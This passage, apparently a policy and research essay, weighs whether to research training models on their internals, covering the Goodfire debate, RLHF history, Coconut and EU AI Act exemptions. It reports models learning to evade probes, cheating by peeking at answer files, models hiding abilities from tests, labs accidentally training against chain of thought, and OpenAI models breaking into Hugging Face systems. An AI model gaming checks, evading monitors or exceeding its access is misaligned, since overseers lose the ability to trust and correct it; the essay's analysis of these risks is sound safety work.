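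The first generation would prefer the cuts in every case. It discounts the third generation's damage relative to the second generation's costs by only 0.1% a year, so it counts damage of 50 as 48.5. By its calculation, the research raises the average cost from 40 to about 44.

A reassuring paper about training on internals could do harm even if it is correct, because an AI lab that reads it might spend less on its other safety checks.

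Quaas and colleagues found that the first generation would turn down free research only if two conditions hold. Its priorities must conflict with those of the generation that acts on the results, and the extra emission cuts made after bad news must be too small to make up for the cuts lost after good news. The Kiel Institute's *Climate Change*, a summary for general readers, describes the first condition as a lack of trust in what future generations will decide. Wilfried Rickels, who co-wrote the study, says there that it can't settle whether to do the research, but that his own view of the two conditions favours doing it.

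An earlier model is closer to what critics fear about frontier labs. In *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz (2013) considered a later generation that may worry less about side effects than the present one. According to Quaas and colleagues, they found that the present generation may choose not to "arm the future" if its successors are strongly biased towards deployment and the research is expensive enough. A safety researcher who thinks labs care too little about oversight is in much the same position as the present generation in this model.

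### Who has to prove what

Nanda accuses opponents of training on internals of making an "isolated demand for rigor". The phrase comes from Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), where Alexander imagines the philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief. Heraclitus argues that nothing stays the same over time, so the rancher's cow is no longer the rancher's. He drops this argument when he wants his own money back from the bank. Doubting that things keep their identity over time is a respectable position, but Heraclitus doubts it only when doing so benefits him.

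Alexander also gives a scientific example, in which an official rejects one study after another that supports the minimum wage, each time for a reasonable methodological reason, then accepts a weak trend in six restaurants as proof that the policy does harm. Alexander's test is whether people apply the same standard to everything else.

Nanda argues that the opponents fail this test. All training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for what its developers want. Labs already do this with a model's behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid doing it with internals. He thinks whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts that nobody knows yet, so he disputes the opponents' confidence that *q* is high.

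Some people on the critics' side are also unsure about *q*. The discussion around *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* leaves open whether Goodfire avoids the usual problem by splitting the training update into meaningful parts and choosing which ones to apply. One commenter thinks some ways of training on interpretability would make every problem worse, but still wants a theory of which ways would be good. If reasonable people disagree this much about *q*, an experiment that could settle it is more valuable.

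One of Nanda's commenters argued that holding internals to a stricter standard is not an isolated demand for rigor, because internals are the last test held out from training. That is a good reason for the stricter standard, but it counts more against training a frontier model on internals than against studying the method in a small model, where nobody's safety depends on the test.

Alexander's test should also apply to the evidence. Critics who discount Goodfire's hallucination result because the model was small should also discount small experiments in which models learned to evade a probe. Goodfire's supporters should not dismiss those experiments as too small if they accept the hallucination result.

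The same commenter also complained that the burden of proof is inverted, because labs use a helpful method until someone proves it harmful. The commenter's main example is training on chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. Anthropic originally did this, and OpenAI had to write a whole paper to argue that it leads to hiding. The commenter says OpenAI still does a version of it in a method called deliberative alignment, without having shown that this avoids the problem.

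This complaint is about adoption, not *q*, and it supports some kinds of research more than others. A convincing proof of harm would lower *a*<sub>H</sub>. The danger is research that makes a method practical before anyone has checked for hidden damage. Such research raises both *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>S</sub>, as in the last column of the table. In the commenter's example, a company sells a technique that seems to stop models from cheating on their training tasks, but nobody has an independent detector they trust to confirm it.

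Nanda replied that the check would be easy, and that somebody else could run it if Goodfire never did. He would probably give it to a junior researcher on MATS, a mentoring programme. But he doesn't think showing that models learn to evade a probe would be enough. Somebody would also have to show that the technique fails at its job, or that the broken tool was useful and important. This was easier for chain of thought, because people can read it and it is clearly useful. He says nobody has really shown that internals do anything important yet, apart from probes that detect misuse.

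That last point weakens his case a little. If labs don't think they are losing anything important, they may keep using the method after an experiment shows that it breaks probes. *a*<sub>H</sub> would then stay high even though the research had worked.

Labs' handling of chain of thought gives some idea of how they respond to warnings. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents at Anthropic. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems to have had unclear priorities about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Another error exposed about 8% of the reasoning in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't notice this error for a long time, and meanwhile it also affected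 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research credits OpenAI with apparently preventing this in its own models.

So a lab can try to avoid a method and still use it by mistake, and *a*<sub>H</sub> has to include this. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the problem in the 4.6 models would have taken a few hours, and that one person could have built a process to catch most such errors in about two weeks. It also says that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable reasoning in its safety case, so these incidents may not show how careful the company is elsewhere. Accidents of this kind are probably less likely with internals, because somebody has to build a system that feeds activations into the reward, while a model's reasoning is text and can be included unintentionally along with the answer.

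Nanda and his commenters disagree about how hard it would be for labs to adopt such a method. He expects that changing a frontier lab's training systems would be such a "massive pain" that labs won't do it soon without large gains and strong political will. After one commenter objected, he conceded that putting a probe's score into the reward would be only "fairly annoying". Another commenter estimated that it would take a few days at most. If Nanda is right, researchers have time to find out whether the method is harmful before any lab uses it, but if the second commenter is right, a lab could be using it within weeks of the first encouraging paper.

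## How likely is a research method to end up in products?

The simplest form of training on internals looks easy for a frontier lab to add, so engineering difficulty alone probably won't keep it out of products. It is less clear whether a lab has a good reason to add it. Past methods have taken from a few months to several years to reach customers.

### How hard is it to add a probe?

In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda conceded that putting a probe's score in the reward would be the easiest way to add model internals to training. He said a lab could run the probe while the model writes its answers, or feed the finished answers through the model again and run the probe then. He still expected some resistance, because training is delicate and a failed run is very expensive.

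The second reading shouldn't add much computation or time. By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token and about six to train on it. Writing an answer and training on it once therefore takes about eight operations per weight for each token, and reading it again adds two, or 25%. The added time should be less than 25%, because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to write it one token at a time. Many reinforcement-learning systems also already run a frozen copy of the model over each answer, to keep the trained model from drifting too far from the original. In principle, a probe could run on that same copy, as in Goodfire's hallucination experiment.

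The commenter who estimated a few days of work said the probe itself would need very little memory and computation. Another pointed out that labs already use many kinds of tasks and feedback in later stages of training, so one more source of reward shouldn't break anything. Labs that have trained with reward models, which work much like probes, should also have most of the software they need.

Some of the work is also further along than the debate suggested. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026) that Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. In February 2026, Goodfire published a post on collecting activations from a model with a trillion weights. Both require reading activations at scale, though neither is training on internals.

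Nanda's concession applies only to the reward version. He thinks regularly retraining the probe would be "very annoying" because it adds a complex, non-standard operation in the middle of training. The commenter who estimated a few days disagreed. If Nanda is right, the easiest method to adopt is one of those that worry him less.

The remaining question is whether the gain is large enough. Goodfire's newer results are more tempting for a frontier lab than its hallucination experiment, because they concern cheating, which labs badly want to stop. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers gave a model arithmetic puzzles and access to a file it wasn't allowed to open. According to Booth, the file held the answers, and ordinarily trained models learned to peek almost every time. A penalty based on the model's internals reduced peeking to at most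 0.4%.

The researchers also tried a simpler fix, removing the attempts that broke the rule, but this did not reliably stop the model from learning to cheat. The penalty's effect carried over when the models moved on to chess problems. Booth reports that the model without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, and the model with it less than 1% of the time.

But the models were about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told TIME that practical use will depend partly on whether the improvements are worth the human effort of finding and interpreting the right internal patterns. A lab might also prefer to fix its training tasks so that there's no answer file to open.

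### Would a frontier lab buy it from Goodfire?

Goodfire needs customers, which is partly why critics worry about it more than about a university group doing the same research. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box* announced its initial funding from investors in 2024. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the next round. In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

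After that announcement, a critic asked McGrath online whether leading AI companies would be among Goodfire's main customers. McGrath called this "highly unlikely" and said they would be terrible customers commercially. Because there are few of them and each would want exclusive rights, he argued, a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. But a deal that large would give the lab a strong incentive to do the work itself, since the technology is close to what labs are already good at. He also expected that good techniques would need major changes to a lab's training system, and Goodfire could hardly help make those changes without revealing how its methods work.

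The critic replied that the most likely route was for Goodfire to be acquired by a lab, after a period as a supplier or partner. An acquisition would avoid most of the problems McGrath raised, because the lab would own the technology and employ the people who understand it. The critic also thought that a reward based on interpretability could be added late in training, without major changes. McGrath's essay gives this some support, since Goodfire expects most of the early benefit of its approach to come in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

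The critic also couldn't see how investors expected to earn their money back, unless through frontier training. Nanda was somewhat confused about this too, but he could imagine investors making a speculative bet on an exciting field, or Goodfire earning money from scientific discoveries. He thought a lab might pay once for the idea and then build its own expertise, but wouldn't pay much more than the cost of rediscovering the work, which he put at no more than about $25 million and probably much less. If he wanted to make money from training on internals, he would sell to companies that adapt open models, because there are more of them and they have less expertise.

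McGrath made one explicit commitment in his exchange with the critic, that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. He also said he would endorse using this kind of technique in a risky setting, such as a frontier training run, only if Goodfire found "a strong solution to the train/test issue", where the issue is the loss of the held-out test. This condition applies only to his endorsement and doesn't bind the company's sales staff.

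The critic then asked McGrath to promise not to take leading AI companies as customers, and McGrath declined. He wanted to be free to sell them tools that monitor a model while people use it, which he considered almost certainly harmless. He also wanted to be free to sell a training method if one ever met his standard, since a good method is useless unless somebody uses it when it matters. He thought some intermediate techniques might be worth selling too, such as ones that reduce hallucinations. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how a good method would reach the models that matter.

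### What happened by late 2026

Goodfire's early customers were not frontier labs. Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors, lists the Japanese internet company Rakuten and two AI-testing organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. It also describes a partnership with Radical AI, a materials-science group. In its funding announcement, Goodfire named Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, and two biology groups, the Arc Institute and Prima Mente. Goodfire also invited teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems" to contact it, which fits poorly with the idea that frontier labs make terrible customers.

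Whether or not a frontier lab uses the method, Goodfire has already turned its approach into a product. The tool, Silico, lets engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article on the news aggregator PulseAugur.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. The price under discussion was at least 200 times Nanda's upper estimate, but Nanda was pricing one set of ideas, while OpenAI was considering a whole company, including its staff.

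OpenAI may also have wanted Goodfire mainly for its ability to read models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In October Cammarata published an essay arguing that neural networks are less opaque than they seem. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons in an old OpenAI model have one main meaning. Neurons like that would make a model's internals easier to read, whether or not anyone trains on them.

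The acquisition didn't happen. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers, according to IT之家's Chinese summary of the reporting, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. In February, McGrath had argued nearly the opposite, expecting each lab to demand exclusivity.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire and three other outside evaluators. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI on what the company calls "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work.

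The critic was right that a frontier lab would want a close relationship with Goodfire, which McGrath had called "highly unlikely" about nine months earlier. But the agreement doesn't obviously break his commitments. OpenAI's description doesn't mention putting a probe's score in the reward, and monitoring is the kind of service McGrath said he wanted to sell. However, "alignment" is broad enough that it could cover adjusting the training by hand until Goodfire's tools no longer detect a problem.

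### Human feedback took about five years

The best-known case of safety research becoming a product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers, and a reward model learns to give the one they prefer a higher score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>),

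where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the scores. If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance is about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in June 2017. They used the method on video games and simulated robots, and taught one of the robots to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019. InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained with the method to follow instructions, became a product in January 2022, about four and a half years after the first paper. ChatGPT followed that November.

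How much of this was due to the 2017 paper is harder to say. A product needs a method, but it also needs a capable model, computing power and a company willing to release it. Let *M* be the date when the method is ready, *M*′ the later date when it would have been ready without the research, and *B* the date when everything else is ready. If the work that remains takes equally long in both cases, the research brings the product forward by

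max(*M*′, *B*) − max(*M*, *B*).

Suppose the method was ready for language models in September 2019, but the product also needed GPT-3, which arrived in about June 2020. If the method would have come a year later without the 2017 paper, it would have been ready in September 2020, three months after GPT-3. The paper would then have brought the method forward by a year but the product by only three months. If the method would have come two years later, the paper would have brought the product forward by fifteen months.

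Researchers were already teaching machines from human preferences before 2017, and the paper's main advance was making this work with large neural networks. That makes a delay of many years unlikely.

Christiano assessed the effect himself in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He thought RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought somebody else would have developed it by then anyway. He added that slowing such work might only lead to faster and more abrupt progress later, once people realised what existing models could do.

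The main InstructGPT model that OpenAI sold for most of 2022 learned by imitating human-written answers and highly rated model answers, according to a list of models the company later published for researchers. Its training used human feedback but not reinforcement learning against a reward model. The model was still good enough to sell, which suggests that ChatGPT would have been possible without RLHF, though worse.

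Commenters on Christiano's essay objected that he underestimated the effect of ChatGPT, which brought a great deal of money and competition into AI. If RLHF helped make ChatGPT popular, even a few months' speed-up could have had large effects. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, separately objected that RLHF fixes shallow problems quickly and leaves deeper ones hidden. RLHF has also caused a problem, because training models towards answers that people rate highly can make chatbots flatter users and sometimes reinforce their delusions, as Booth describes.

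Nobody knows *M*′, so giving a single number based on these dates would be overconfident. But a speed-up of months to perhaps a year or so fits the evidence better than one of five years, which is simply the time between the paper and the product.

### From reading models to building them

Interpretability findings have also shaped how people build models, sometimes very quickly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists several examples to answer sceptics who doubt that the field leads to improvements.

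The oldest example on his list is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a classifier responds to. They noticed that the first layer of a leading classifier was missing useful detail, so they made its filters smaller and spaced them more closely. The new version was more accurate. Zeiler founded an image-recognition company, Clarifai, that same year. The lag was short because the researcher was also the entrepreneur, as is the case at Goodfire.

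In a slower example, Anthropic described induction heads in March 2022. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In December 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this finding to test a different kind of model, one that handles long texts with less computation. They found that existing versions were bad at recalling earlier words, and designed a new one, H3, to fix this. Parts of H3 went into Mamba, which Dao helped design a year later. In March 2024, the company AI21 Labs released Jamba, a language model built partly on Mamba.

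The product came two years after the interpretability finding, but the finding probably saved much less than two years. Fu and colleagues also used a recall test that was several years older and unrelated to induction heads, and that test would probably have revealed much of the same weakness. This fits the doubts in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which examined H3.

Potts listed many successes, but he was arguing for his field and had no reason to count the findings that led to no improvements. His list shows that interpretability can improve models, but we can't infer much from it about how often that happens.

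### Reasoning without words

Coconut, a method from Meta, is a useful comparison because it also has safety drawbacks. Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed it in December 2024 as a way for a model to reason without writing out steps that people can read. The model feeds its activations directly into its next step instead of turning them into a word and reading that word back in.

Coconut, which has a model reason in wordless steps, had mixed results on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It got 97% right on logic puzzles that require planning, compared with about 78% for written reasoning. On school maths problems it got only about 34%, compared with 43% for written reasoning. Training was also slower, because the model has to compute the wordless steps one at a time.

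Almost two years later, no frontier lab has been confirmed to use Coconut in a flagship product. Labs keep many details of their models secret, so this is weak evidence about what they do internally. But in November 2026, Booth still described researchers as relying on a model's written chain of thought, even as it becomes less trustworthy.

Coconut may have failed to spread because it wasn't good enough. That would fit Nanda's view that labs change their training only for a large gain. Safety concerns may also have contributed. In July 2025, researchers from several leading labs and other groups jointly urged developers to preserve readable reasoning where they could, and named reasoning in activations as a threat to it. Coconut hasn't yet made any known frontier product arrive sooner.

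### How much sooner would labs train on internals?

There seems to be no good study of how long AI methods usually take to go from publication to adoption. Such a study would be difficult to do well because labs don't publish everything they use, and people remember the papers that led to products much better than the thousands that didn't. A few famous cases can't show how likely a typical method is to be adopted.

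They do suggest checking what else the product depends on, though. The RLHF product also needed better language models, so making the method available earlier didn't bring the product forward by the same amount. Training on internals has fewer remaining prerequisites. Frontier models exist, labs already run probes on some of them, and adding a probe to the reward may take only days. In the formula above, *B* has largely passed, so almost any time research saves on the method could also be saved on the product.

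How much time outside research saves depends on how soon the labs would have produced the same result themselves. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that is already interested in the topic, and he says that researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have worked on it too. If there is a 50% chance each year that somebody inside a lab would produce an equally convincing result, the labs would wait two years on average without outside research. If the chance is 80%, the average wait would be fifteen months.

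These numbers are invented, but they show why the engineering argument is awkward for both sides. Critics' case against the research depends on labs being likely to adopt the method, which they are if it is easy to add. But the easier it is to add, the sooner labs would probably try it without Goodfire's help. Defenders who say that a lab could simply redo the work are also implying that labs wouldn't find the method very hard to use, which makes adoption more likely.

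Outside researchers have the most influence over whether a lab thinks the method is worth trying. Engineers inside a lab can show their managers a public result in which cheating falls from almost every attempt to almost none, and the managers may not ask how well the lab's other probes still work.

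## Why put the safeguards at deployment rather than on research?

If a frontier lab could add a probe to its training within days, somebody should check the method before people depend on the resulting model. One view is that this check should happen at deployment and that nobody should hold back the experiments. Its supporters argue that a method has many uses, that the harm depends on how it is used, that people know more about the harm when that use is near, and that a company deploying a system is easier to identify, test and sue than someone who reads a paper.

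### Motors and blenders

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, used the example of an electric motor to illustrate the first two claims in June 2024. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so he thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. He was opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it. He wanted governments to regulate applications and leave research and development alone, and he warned that developers would stop building basic technology if the law made them liable for what others did with it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it applied to models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

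Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a fuller version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker emails an employee to get a password or other access. The attacker collects public posts, picks a target and asks a model for a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the model can't distinguish phishing from marketing because the plan that joins the tasks exists only in the attacker's software. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. They think regulators are right to focus on the use of AI more than on its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

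Goodfire's case illustrates the third claim. When its researchers trained a small model to hallucinate less, nobody could say which company might use the method, on what model, or what tools that model would control. A lab that is about to release a model can answer most of these questions. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's risks are hard to know before deployment. Their view counts against relying on a single safety check just before release. It supports monitoring systems after release and investing in what they call resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

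The fourth claim depends on tracing harm back to its cause. A deployer can be identified and usually has some money, so a regulator can inspect its system and a court can make it pay. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that holding companies responsible in this way works better for cars, where a product failure is fairly easy to identify, than for social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do. Training on internals could easily present the same difficulty as social media, because if a model deceived a customer, it would be difficult to prove that a probe in its training was the reason.

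Ng's comparison doesn't quite fit training on internals, because the critics fear damage to the model itself, which would be present in every product that uses it. But that damage can harm people only if somebody uses the model. A small model that has learned to evade a probe harms nobody while it is unused on a researcher's computer.

### When may a scientist leave prevention to others?

Even if safeguards work best at deployment, researchers may still have obligations to the public while those safeguards are weak or missing. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) examines scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may ignore how others are likely to use their knowledge. One of its examples is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb and said that scientists go ahead with something "technically sweet"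 and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

Douglas begins by comparing scientists with people who make physical tools. We expect a company that sells household cleaning chemicals to consider whether its customers will make illegal drugs with them, even though it doesn't intend this. Knowledge is also a tool, so we need a reason to treat scientists differently. Uncertainty about how others will use the knowledge isn't a good enough reason. A government that lets companies sell weapons to rebels in a civil war can't be sure what the rebels will do with them, but it still has to consider what they might do.

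The best defence he finds is a division of moral labour, in which people take on different responsibilities to achieve a moral goal more efficiently. A lawyer argues for one client and relies on the legal system to produce just verdicts. Similarly, scientists could pursue knowledge while governments or expert bodies assess its likely uses. These bodies could combine scientific, security and ethical expertise, assess a whole class of research at once, and save scientists from duplicating the work.

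Douglas sees two difficulties with this arrangement. First, it excuses scientists only if the people responsible for preventing misuse do their share, and in 2014 he doubted that they did. Ethics committees generally looked at how researchers carried out a study, not at what others might do with the results, and most funders didn't consider harmful uses. Second, even with good regulators, scientists could easily make a quick assessment in the rare cases where the risk of serious misuse is clear. He concludes that scientists may leave prevention to others except in those cases. This doesn't help much in a dispute about dangerous research, because such disputes are usually about cases where somebody sees a clear and serious risk.

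This demand is fairly light for Goodfire, because an assessment can end with a decision to go ahead. McGrath's discussion of the held-out test is the kind of assessment Douglas asks for, even if critics disagree with its conclusion. A researcher who refused to consider how labs might use the method would be harder to excuse.

### What EU law exempts

The European Union's AI Act puts much of this division of labour into law. Its rules mostly concern specific uses of AI, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but classes it as high-risk elsewhere and lets companies use it if they meet strict requirements.

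Two exemptions protect research:

- Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that somebody has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before somebody puts it on the market or into service.

Article 2(6) therefore exempts a finished tool that exists only for science, while Article 2(8) exempts the work that comes before a product, including work by companies. An ordinary commercial chatbot doesn't become exempt when a lab uses it for research, because its developer didn't build it solely for that purpose.

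The research exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a company puts a system into service. Putting a system into service includes a company's own use of it for its intended purpose, so internal deployment can bring a system under the Act before any public release. The exemption also does not cover real-world testing, meaning temporary trials outside a laboratory or simulation.

Developers can still run such trials. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, Article 60 requires a testing plan approved by the national authority and, in most cases, informed consent from participants. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial can last up to six months and may be extended by another six.

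| Activity | Does a research exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Training a small model against a probe for a paper | Yes |
| Testing a recruitment tool on invented applicants | Yes, under Article 2(8) |
| Testing the tool on real applicants | No, and Article 60 sets conditions |
| Using the tool to hire the company's own staff | No, because the company has put it into service |
| Selling the tool | No |

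In practice, the boundary between research and deployment is less clear. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which discusses medical AI, suggests that running a system only for technical checks may still count as development if the checks are unrelated to its clinical purpose. It also describes ways a developer might exploit the unclear boundary, such as deploying the system abroad or adding live data to a simulation. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that the Act's duties could apply to researchers in many more cases than they realise.

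In its February 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the European Commission accepts that developers may experiment with manipulative techniques that the AI Act would forbid in a consumer product. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, the main test is the provider's stated purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission also promised to prioritize clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8) in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

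Data-protection law has a more detailed test of what counts as research. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) describes new guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which list six signs of genuine scientific research, including verifiable results and freedom from undue pressure. Research can qualify even if it also serves commercial interests. The guidelines show that regulators can define research without excluding companies, though they don't determine what the AI Act exempts.

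At deployment, the EU AI Act puts duties on companies that regulators can identify. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess it or have an outside body do so, declare that it meets the rules, and register it in an EU database (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

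Regulators therefore do only part of the job they would have under Douglas's argument. The Act's high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for, so training a model on its internals wouldn't put it in that category. Separate rules for general-purpose models come closer to covering such training, because developers must document how they trained a model and show the documents to the authorities on request. But the Act itself doesn't specify a test of whether a lab's lie detectors still work after training.

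### What if the harm becomes clear too late?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still change it fairly easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. A safeguard at deployment could therefore come too late.

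Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They say that regulators were slow to deal with social media, and that slow regulation would be a problem even if AI spread no faster than it does now. Their main reply is that organisations have been slow to adopt AI for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, which gives regulators time. Their argument, made in 2025, concerns the spread of AI through the wider economy, but a frontier lab can change its training without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise.

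In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků argues for acting earlier. He says that some dangers appear only after release, and that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day despite extensive testing. He also thinks a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide its dangerous abilities. He wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too risky to develop. But his argument is about powerful systems, and it gives little reason to stop an experiment on a small model that could never do much damage.

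Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct, because he doubted that anyone could predict their effects well enough. A lab could follow this advice by keeping a version of its model trained without the new method, so that it could switch back. This wouldn't help much if the lab had published the new model's weights, since it couldn't recall the downloaded copies.

The dilemma also comes partly from ignorance, which early experiments can reduce while change is still easy. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on AI's risks and to consider how any AI policy affects the gathering of evidence. Discouraging experiments on training methods would make that evidence harder to gather.

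### What if the company profits from opening the gate?

A lab that decides for itself whether to release a model will compare its own gain with its own expected loss. Suppose a release would earn the lab 10 and has a 2% chance of doing harm of 1,000, almost all of it to other people. The expected harm is 20, so if we ignore benefits to users, the lab shouldn't release the model. But if courts would make the lab pay for only 20% of the harm, its expected loss is 4, and it can expect to gain 6 by releasing the model. The lab has a financial reason to hold back only if it would have to pay for more than half of the harm. It also can't pay more than it owns, so liability is least effective at deterring the largest harms.

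Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows how a company can weaken a voluntary commitment. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

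Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that its tests often couldn't show definitively whether a model had passed a threshold, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It also said that the old policy had made it develop better safeguards and had encouraged other labs to adopt similar frameworks. The new policy sets public, nonbinding safety goals and requires risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

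These reasons are plausible, and the change doesn't show that Anthropic released an unsafe model. But by its own account, the company changed the policy before it reached the levels where the old requirements might have been impossible to meet, which is when a pledge to pause matters most. The history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. Revisions can improve a policy, but outsiders can't rely on a pledge that the company can rewrite whenever it becomes too hard to keep.

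This conflict of interest is a good reason to give a regulator, independent auditor or other outside body the power to stop a release. Moving the safeguards to research wouldn't remove the conflict, because frontier labs would have the same incentives when deciding what to study. And if outside researchers held back, the public would have less evidence about the labs' methods.

Some people who favour regulating use would still object to letting a government restrict what AI companies can release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan oppose such restrictions because these respond to predicted harms and burden companies for what malicious users do with their products. They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, though they admit that the American government has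 done little of this. They object less to voluntary testing before release.

Their point about malicious users is much weaker in the Goodfire dispute, because a rule about how a lab trains its model would restrict the party responsible for the risk. Their objection to acting on predicted harms still applies, since nobody has shown that training on internals has made a frontier model dangerous.

### What if the method damages the tests?

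Even an independent, honest and well-paid gatekeeper could be fooled if training on internals makes a dangerous model look safe. That is why the held-out-test objection is the most serious of the three objections to the deployment view.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deceptive AI as an engineering problem. They expect organisations to require a system to perform well in less important work before trusting it with more important work. But a model that behaved well until it had enough power would pass those early trials. They also say that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals, but a bad training method could take that advantage away.

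Their stronger reply is that many defences don't depend on reading the model. A bank can limit an AI system's spending, and a lab can restrict its internet access, however the developer trained it. These measures reduce the damage a deceptive model can do, although they don't reveal that it is deceptive.

A gatekeeper could also require the lab to disclose how it trained the model, so that inspectors know which tests to discount. This depends on accurate records, but Anthropic's accidents with chain of thought suggest that a lab may not know it has spoiled a test.

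Inspectors also need to know which tests still work after which kinds of training. To find out, researchers have to train models with the disputed methods and then try to catch those models deceiving people. They can start with small models, but they need to do this before a frontier lab adopts the method. Otherwise, inspectors could discover at release that their tests no longer work and have no reliable way to tell whether the model is safe.

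## What harm can AI research do before anything is released?

Research on the most capable models can harm outsiders before any product exists to check. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only for internal research.

A model can also be dangerous before release if somebody steals it. A thief who copies the file containing its weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Internal use is risky too, because a lab may give a new model access to its code and computers long before customers can use it.

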